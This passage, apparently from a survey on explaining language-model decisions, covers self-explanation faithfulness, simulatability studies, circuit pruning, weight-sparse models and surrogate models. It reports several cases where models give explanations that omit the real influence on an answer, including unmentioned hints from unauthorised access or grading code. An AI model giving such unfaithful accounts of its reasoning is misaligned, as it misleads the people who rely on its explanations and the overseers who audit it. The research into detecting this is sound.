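The correlation for GPT-4o's three pairs is −0.50. Three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions, which gives a score of −0.34. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made its answers more cautious about stereotypes, and its explanations did not mention this.

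GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, but its omission was arguably worse. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, it became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent, yet its explanations never mentioned wealth as a reason. A single score can therefore hide the omission that matters most to the people affected.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In one medical case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, but Claude never mentioned it and nearly always cited her vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

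These samples are too small to rank the models. The 90% intervals on the social questions run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, reused the measure with 20 questions per dataset to find out what makes explanations more faithful. They report that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises. On the medical questions, the most accurate of their three models scored 0.17 and the least accurate 0.29, but both intervals include 0 and overlap almost completely. The same applies to their finding that instruction tuning helps, which is based on increases from 0.08 to 0.22 for one model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for another.

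The measure also changes only one thing at a time, so each fact has an effect of 0 under model OR. An explanation that correctly named both facts would appear to cite two irrelevant facts. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### Whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

Simulatability tests the explanation as a whole. Suppose an observer knows that the model refused an applicant with missed payments and no income, and has to predict its decision on an applicant whose only problem is having no income. The explanation "Either problem is enough for a refusal" lets the observer correctly predict that model OR will refuse, and "I refuse only when both problems are present" lets them correctly predict that model AND will not. "The applicant has missed payments and no income" is true in both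 cases but doesn't help the observer predict either decision.

The investigator measures how often the observer predicts correctly without the explanation and then with it. Adding 9 percentage points is harder from 90% than from 50%, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a February 2026 paper, divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. The result is the normalised simulatability gain:

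NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. A negative gain means the explanation misleads the observer. The test needs only the model's text, so it works equally well on a quantized copy.

The paper evaluated 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes, income and staff turnover, as well as moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The two cases in each of the 7,000 pairs differed in at most two features. For most datasets, both cases were real rows, which avoids implausible cases such as a medical record that contradicts itself. Five other language models acted as observers.

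Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models by 4 to 11 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas dataset to 43% on the diabetes dataset.

Some of the remaining gap comes from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could predict, but most of it has some other cause. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with the measured 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

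There were also some bad failures that the average doesn't show. When shown the explanation, all five observers were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

### Explanations written by other models

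An explanation might help only because it adds sensible remarks about heart disease, which any capable model could supply. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
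| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets this as evidence of self-knowledge. Reasoning models might instead be consulting the reasoning they have just written, but the Gemma models don't reason before answering, and their own explanations were still slightly better.

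Explanations from models with no access to the workings of the model that made the decisions gave observers roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned must have been general knowledge about how such models classify such cases.

### Unusual behaviour in open-ended prompts

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a much less favourable result. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

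For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The parameter names suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce, and the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in 1 of 30 responses.

Each edit yields a yes-or-no question for an observer, such as "Would renaming the parameters change the description of the range?" The answer counts as yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points. The "no" cases are hard to spot because the investigator thought those edits were promising enough to test.

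Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behavior, then gave the explanations to five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on the investigators' findings. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

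The written reasoning could be just as unhelpful. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

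Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. In a table of patients, the relevant features have names and the model probably uses them in ordinary ways, so a conventional explanation is often right. Their own pipeline selected for unexpected behaviour, which is hard to explain from general knowledge.

Luo and colleagues' results support this explanation. They applied the same gain formula to cases with a hidden influence, where a hint had changed the model's answer. The gain was −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.19 for Gemma-4-12B, although the interval for Qwen includes zero. If a model followed the hint but gave factual reasons, an observer would presumably expect the same answer without the hint. Selecting such cases may therefore be enough to make a positive gain negative.

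The size of the edits is a less convincing explanation, because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached the same conclusion when it varied the maximum number of changed features, and renaming two parameters is a small edit.

The choice of formula can't explain the disagreement either, since dividing by the remaining gap never changes the sign of the gain. The information observers had before reading the explanation may matter more. In the positive study they saw only the model's answer, while in the negative one they saw a whole conversation, which may already have contained the useful clues. The strength of the observers explains why the trained explanations helped some of them and misled others, but not why the untrained explanations helped none. Neither study ran both sets of tasks with the same models and observers, which would settle much of the disagreement.

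### Human readers

These studies use language models as observers, although the readers of explanations are usually people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then did both again with GPT-4's explanation shown.

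Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of only about 5%. The difference is 14 predictions out of 700, so it could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that increase may come from seeing the question a second time, but the result still shows the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described, that an explanation can make people more confident without making them much better informed.

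The results also depended on how the question changed. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the new version added background facts, and from 36% to 40% when it reversed an assumption, as in "If there were no king of France but a president instead". When GPT-3.5 wrote the new version, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

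In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations, about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Large gains for automated observers are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help an applicant or a loan officer.

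### Attribution scores in words

Researchers can also use simulatability to compare explanations as different as a heat map and a paragraph of reasoning. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned attribution scores into sentences and compared them with models' own rationales. The scores came from MExGen, which alters parts of the input text and measures the effect on the output (*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*). The study did not include gradient scores.

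Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without seeing an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much the share of exactly correct predictions changed with the explanation, in percentage points, as a range over the three models.

| Explanation | Change |
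|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| "The model mainly relies on" the top-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The top-scoring sentence and its top-scoring words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| The model's reason, given after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Top-scoring evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The top-scoring word alone | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Single words did not help, which weakens the case for heat maps that score one token at a time. Fluent rewriting helped much less than a rigid template that quoted the sentence. Sentence-level attribution also did better than the reasons models gave after answering, but not better than their step-by-step reasoning.

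Step-by-step reasoning may have done best partly because it revealed the answer. In one of the study's examples, the reasoning notes that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question asks when that office was founded. The observer could easily predict that the model would decline to answer. Reasoning from one model also helped to predict the others. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so most of its benefit came from information about the passage.

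*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* reports that MExGen's scores are more faithful than models' explanations of themselves. This is compatible with the ranking here, because a score can correctly identify the sentence an answer depended on without showing what the model would do with a different question.

### Making explanations and decisions agree

Alon and colleagues combine the two kinds of explanation by using attribution scores to guide what the model writes. Their method, Faithfulness Serum, uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that also accounts for word order. It works as follows:

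1. Compute a relevance score R_i between 0 and 1 for each token of the question, with the first token of the model's answer as the output to explain.
2. Ask the model for its reasons.
3. While it writes them, add a multiple of R_i to the attention that it pays to token i in three middle layers:

A′_i = A_i + α·R_i

If α is too small, the explanation stays the same, and if α is too large, the text becomes repetitive. They chose the largest value that left most of the text readable, which was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For each kind of hint, they tested the method on 1,000 questions where the hint had changed the answer. A language model judged whether each explanation attributed the answer to the hint.

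| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 8.6% to 15.9% | 14.1% to 29.6% |
| Answer in the metadata | 3.0% to 10.0% | 11.6% to 22.3% |
| Someone's opinion | 36.1% to 47.7% | 66.3% to 69.1% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% to 10.7% | 14.4% to 17.3% |

All eight rates increased, but most remained low. Asking Llama directly to name any hint from outside the question, without changing its attention, raised the first rate from 8.6% to 48.3% and worked better than the method for three of the four hints. On Qwen, the method worked better for three of the four.

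The test includes only cases where the hint changed the answer, so it can't rule out that directing attention to a hint could make the model mention it whether or not it had mattered. Relevance scores depend on the answer the model gave and worked better than scores based on attention alone, which is somewhat reassuring. But the method still needs to be tested on hints that didn't change the answer.

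Luo and colleagues instead change the decision to fit the explanation. After the model has answered, a second language model removes from the question every concept that the explanation does not cite as an influence. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. If an explanation of a refusal never mentions gender, the final decision can't depend on gender, as long as the second model removes all traces of it. On the questions with influential hints, the method raised the correlation between stated and measured influences from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The simulatability gain rose to 0.21 and 0.13 respectively, though both intervals start at zero.

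This is attractive when the hidden influence should not have counted, but it can also remove legitimate facts. Suppose model OR refuses the applicant with both problems and mentions only the missed payments. The method deletes the lack of income, and the model refuses again, this time in a way that depends on the missed payments. The applicant clears them and reapplies with a complete file, and the model refuses again because of the lack of income.

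### Accurate predictions from a false explanation

An explanation can support good predictions and still be wrong about how the model decides. Suppose a model refuses everyone without an income and ignores payment records, but its stated reason is missed payments. If 90% of real files show both problems or neither, an observer who believes the explanation will predict 90% of decisions correctly. If the observer got 70% right without it, the false explanation has a normalised gain of 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%.

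Realistic test cases make this mistake harder to detect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes most of its pairs from real data so that they are plausible, but real data also preserves the correlations that let a wrong reason predict well. Separating the two reasons requires files with only one of the problems, which may be rare. An artificial edit can easily produce such files, but the resulting applicant may be unlike any the model would normally encounter.

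Even perfect predictions would not show how the model computes its answers, because different procedures can give the same answer to every input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues accept part of this limitation. They ask whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning, and treat whether writing it helped produce the answer as a separate question. They expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the written text will less often help produce the decision.

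Reliable predictions of the model's answers may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, provided they cover the changes the applicant could make. A developer who wants to remove a fault from the model needs to know which components produce it, and a test that examines only the model's answers cannot identify them.

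## Pruning a model to the parts that a behaviour needs

To find the components behind a behaviour, researchers can delete parts of the model and check whether the behaviour survives. If a language model still closes brackets correctly after they remove 99% of it, the remaining 1% may explain how it does so.

### Short descriptions as explanations

The case for preferring small circuits rests on the principle of minimum description length, which ranks explanations by the number of bits needed to write them down. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to neural networks by adding two costs:

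total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are the extra information a reader would need to recover what the model actually does from the explanation. Suppose model AND has decided 1,000 loan files, and someone explains it as "refuses applicants with missed payments". Adding "if they also have no income" would take, say, 50 bits, and listing one exception among 1,000 files takes about 10. If the short explanation is wrong about 20 applicants, the corrections take 200 bits, so the full rule is shorter overall. If it is wrong about only two, they take 20 bits, so the short explanation is still shorter with its corrections, although it is false. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the error first, then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

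Counting parts is an imperfect way to measure length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Describing the activations at one token means stating which L of the D entries are active and how strongly. With B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

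L · (B + log₂ D) bits

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active and B = 7, the result is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for writing out all 768 activations. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active entry. That is as sparse as a description can be, but it takes about 2,006 bits by the same formula and amounts to a lookup table. (The paper's own figure, 13,993, seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.)

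The same conflict arises with only two facts. Suppose one applicant in five has missed payments and, independently, one in five has no income. With one dictionary entry per problem, an applicant's file has 0.40 active entries on average. Adding a third entry for "both problems" reduces this to 0.36 but raises the average description length from 1.44 to 1.51 bits.

### Learning which parts to keep

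Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, balanced error against size with learned masks. The units they could remove, called nodes, were very small: single neurons, or single numbers that a layer reads from or adds to the running total. For each task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every node i a gate g_i, which is 1 (open) or 0 (closed). An adjustable number τ_i between −1 and 1 sets the gate, which is open when τ_i is positive.
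2. Run the model on examples of the task. A node with an open gate works as usual. A closed gate replaces the node's activation z_i with its average over the training text, μ_i:

   z_i → g_i·z_i + (1 − g_i)·μ_i

3. Compute a joint loss, where λ sets the price of keeping a node:

   L = task error + λ · Σ_i g_i

4. Adjust the numbers τ_i by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone. The gate jumps from 0 to 1, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere. The backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.
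5. After many rounds, search for the number of nodes at which the task error just meets a target. The usual target was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The gates are the same for every prompt and position, so the result describes a task rather than a single answer. After pruning, the researchers also rescale and shift the final logits because pruned models are often badly calibrated, but they are unsure whether this adjustment is legitimate in general.

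Step 2 is mean ablation. It removes a node's information about a particular input but keeps the node's usual level, which the rest of the model may depend on. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on real text. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass. Mean ablation can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal operation, so the validity problem arises inside the model too.

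Relevance scores offer a quicker way to choose what to delete. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that includes AttnLRP, to find and remove irrelevant components of Llama and OPT models. They report large reductions in size with little loss of performance, and also delete circuits behind unwanted behaviour such as toxic outputs. But relevance scores rate each component separately, whereas learned masks are adjusted together. Gao and colleagues needed far larger circuits to reach the same task error when they kept the nodes ranked highest by gradient attribution than when they learned masks.

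### Training a model to have small circuits

Pruning an ordinary model tends to leave a circuit too large to understand. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Gao and colleagues therefore trained new models with very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced how many weights they kept. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

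They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which the next token must be one of two options. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between the nodes that remain after pruning. On average, a sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted the training text equally well.

The clearest example closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

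1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model outputs.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so they can do little else. For a harder task, counting nested brackets, the components that the researchers described have 283 edges, and those they left out have another 1,217.

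### Testing a circuit

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is gone. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, write the two tests as

sufficiency = Q(circuit kept, rest averaged) / Q(whole model)

necessity = Q(whole model) − Q(circuit averaged, rest kept)

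where Q is the average amount by which the logits of correct answers exceed those of wrong ones.

Learned masks are trained to keep parts of the model that are sufficient for a behaviour, so those parts are expected to pass a test of sufficiency. Testing whether they are also necessary is a more independent check. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of the few nodes in their circuits with their average values and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks dropped severely.

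The best evidence for their bracket-counting circuit is that they used it to predict a mistake the model makes. The task is to end a Python list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. In the circuit, one channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its value over all preceding tokens. A second head compares this average with a threshold, which determines whether the model outputs one bracket or two. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, because two opening brackets make up 20% of 10 tokens but only 2% of 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. They also got it to put two closing brackets after a simple list by adding a comment with an unmatched bracket before the list.

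Both tricks worked on the full, unpruned model, and the long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. Few of the explanations in earlier sections have led to such a specific and surprising prediction.

However, these successes are few. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, including time removing leftover nodes by hand. In the circuits for more complex tasks, some nodes still had several roles. The title of a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raises a further doubt. By contrast, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) claims that even single weights appear interpretable.

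### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so a bank would not be using one. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They propose using bridges to link sparse models to dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward block that translates activations in both directions. The training penalizes translation errors and wrong outputs from hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

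In one experiment, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers computed the change that would turn "double" into "single" in the sparse model's channel for the type of mark, then used the bridge to translate this change for the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These preliminary results show that the dense model responds to the translated change as expected, but not that it uses the same circuit.

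Yan and colleagues work directly on the dense model, approximating a weight matrix W by a product A·B of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and outputs. They rank these units by gradient attribution and keep the highest-ranked. In GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices and fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a weight-sparse model with equally many nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), using 20.6 million tokens of data instead of 2.9 billion. The new circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks, whereas removing the weight-sparse model's circuits did little harm or even helped on two of them.

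This approach looks more practical than training sparse models from scratch, and it worked on Qwen3.5-27B. But only one matrix was replaced in that model, so each circuit covers one step of a long computation. The sufficiency and necessity scores also compare each circuit with the altered model, so they don't measure errors introduced by replacing the original weights.

### Splitting the weights into parts

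A mask for a whole task keeps the same components for every input, although a model probably uses different ones for different texts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the company Goodfire, look for the parts of the weights that matter on each input. They write every weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ

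Each part responds to one pattern V_c in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern U_c to the output. A second network learns to estimate the importance g_c of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a number m_c between g_c and 1. A part with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can be on, off or in between, and the model's output should hardly change for any combination. There are too many combinations to test, so the researchers use random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimizer selects to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage parts that are needed on many tokens.

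Requiring every combination to work prevents the method from producing another lookup table. Otherwise, it could create a separate part for each training text and reproduce the output perfectly by switching on only that part. The requirement rules this out because the parts created for other texts may also be on, and they would make the output wrong.

If we treat each fact in the loan models as a part, then for the refused applicant (1, 1), both parts need an importance of 1 under AND. Under OR, only one does, because the applicant is refused whatever happens to the other. The number of important parts therefore distinguishes the two models, but under OR the choice of which fact to keep is arbitrary.

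Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Keeping only the needed parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The parts that were kept therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

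They then looked for the parts behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small circuit in two ways, with and without adversarial combinations:

| | Parts | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability under adversarial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without adversarial combinations | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
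| Search with adversarial combinations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But together they make "her" more likely than the full model does, which suggests that they leave something out. In the full model, other parts make different words more likely, and the six parts cannot counteract these when an adversary switches them on. The larger circuit accounts for more of this competition, but the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

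They believe the same problem affects any search for circuits that uses masks without adversarial combinations, which would include the OpenAI study. Their own result is also incomplete. An adversary with 20 optimization steps changed the full model's predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but 320 steps destroyed them (40.2). Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up meaningless noise from many unused parts, and nobody knows how much robustness is enough.

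Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether their method shortens the right description. It shortens the description of the weights used on an input, which is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, including what happens when parts interact in nonlinear steps. Some of their parts, for instance, seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on whether the incoming pattern was positive or negative. They also trace how parts influence each other using gradients, which can miss an influence that has saturated.

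### Fewer weights without more clarity

Pruning a network does not necessarily make it easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They removed 20% of the weights at a time, retraining after each round, and measured interpretability by counting the units that responded to a recognisable concept, such as a texture or an object. The count stayed about the same until fewer than 17% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy.

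The study is old, and its method removed connections but kept every unit, so each unit could keep doing what it did before. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar finding for a vision transformer. Pruning made the model's weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular. OpenAI's sparse circuits differ because the model learned its task under a sparsity constraint and people checked what the remaining nodes did.

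### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can contain more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour without error, and each could be read as more than one arrangement of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for each in the network, and found that both matched perfectly in several places.

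Larger models show a related instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 vary between inputs even when researchers measure each component's effect exactly instead of estimating it from gradients. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that one task can have circuits with no connections in common.

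Different circuits might still be versions of one mechanism, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found evidence against this. It varied defensible choices such as the type of ablation, the measure of error and the wording of the prompts. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so the searches do find some real structure, but what the circuits did was practically uncorrelated.

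Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. A developer who only wants to predict or change the model's behaviour could use any circuit that allows this. An auditor who has to say why the model refused someone has a harder task, because two perfect circuits could support different reasons.

### Agreement that ends with the familiar data

A simplified model may also fail to match the original on data unlike that used to simplify it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to close each bracket with the right type, which requires the second attention layer to find the most recent bracket still open.

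This layer compares a list of numbers from the current position, called a query, with one from each earlier position, called a key. The researchers simplified the queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures with new combinations of bracket types. On new structures with the same maximum depth, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The directions that were kept apparently captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar structures but not for new ones.

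Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, and someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original. It gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it out. The simplified model matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

The gap also appeared in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. It was widest for tasks that need exact copying, such as repeating a variable name. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so changing the data does not always expose a difference. These models are tiny by current standards, and the study simplified only one component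 at a time.

The loan models show how complete the illusion can be. Suppose that in a bank's records every applicant has both problems or neither, and 30% have both. A researcher prunes away the lack of income, x2, by replacing it with its average, 0.3:

AND: f = 0.3·x1

OR: f = 0.3 + 0.7·x1

After the output is rescaled and shifted, as in the OpenAI study, both become exactly f = x1. The pruned model makes no errors on the bank's records, and by the standard of description length it beats the full rule, since there are no exceptions to list. Keeping x2 instead would work equally well. Then the bank receives applicants with only one of the problems:

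| Applicant | Pruned model (x1) | Model AND | Model OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, has income | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| Clean record, no income | Approves | Approves | Refuses |

The same pruned model is now wrong about one applicant under AND and about the other under OR.

A necessity test on the old records does not reliably give a warning. Replacing x1 with its average of 0.3 leaves 0.3·x2 under AND and 0.3 + 0.7·x2 under OR. If the bank refuses anyone with a score above 0.5, AND then refuses nobody while OR still makes every decision correctly, so the missed payments seem necessary only under AND. If 60% of the applicants had both problems, the average would be 0.6. AND would then make every decision correctly and OR would refuse everyone, so the missed payments would seem necessary only under OR. Running the original model on two invented files, each with only one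 of the problems, would settle the question.

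## Explaining a large model through a smaller or compressed one

Pruning requires the target model's weights, which a bank that rents a language model from another company doesn't have. The bank may not get probabilities either. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their study of surrogates because users of those models get no probabilities. Cost can be another obstacle. LIME, which scores words by running the model on altered copies of a prompt, often needs about 1,000 runs for one explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way would cost more than $100.

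Investigators can get around these obstacles by studying a surrogate. This may be a simple model fitted to the target's answers, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a linear formula. It may also be a smaller, open language model that somebody else trained, or a compressed copy of the target. A compressed copy only reduces the computation needed, since making one requires the target's weights. Even when a surrogate gives the same answers as the target, its explanations may not hold for the target.

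### Fitting a simple model to the target's answers

To distil a target f into a simple surrogate g, an investigator trains g on the target's outputs instead of the correct answers. The usual objective balances fidelity against simplicity:

minimise E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + λ·Ω(g)

The first term is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. Ω(g) measures the surrogate's complexity, such as the number of splits in a decision tree, and λ sets the weight of the complexity penalty.

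Suppose the four possible loan files are equally common and the target is model AND. A tree with two splits, one for each fact, reproduces every decision, so its total loss is just the penalty for the splits, 2λ. A tree with no splits gives every file the average score of 0.25, for a loss of 0.1875. A tree with one split has a loss of 0.125 + λ, which is never the lowest of the three. The best tree is therefore the exact rule when λ is below about 0.094, and above that it is the tree with no splits, which uses neither fact.

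A linear surrogate has a different problem. The best linear fits to the two loan models are

AND: g = −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

OR: g = 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

Both facts have a weight of 0.5 in both formulas, so someone who reads the weights as importance scores can't tell the models apart. How faithful these surrogates look also depends on the measure. Each explains only two thirds of the variation in its target's output, but if a score above 0.5 counts as a refusal, each reproduces all four of its target's decisions.

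Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to small neural networks that predict a number. The measure of fidelity was the share of variation explained:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. In predicting the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs did better than the surrogate, with an R² of 0.78. High fidelity to a network therefore doesn't make a surrogate a good description of what drives medical costs.

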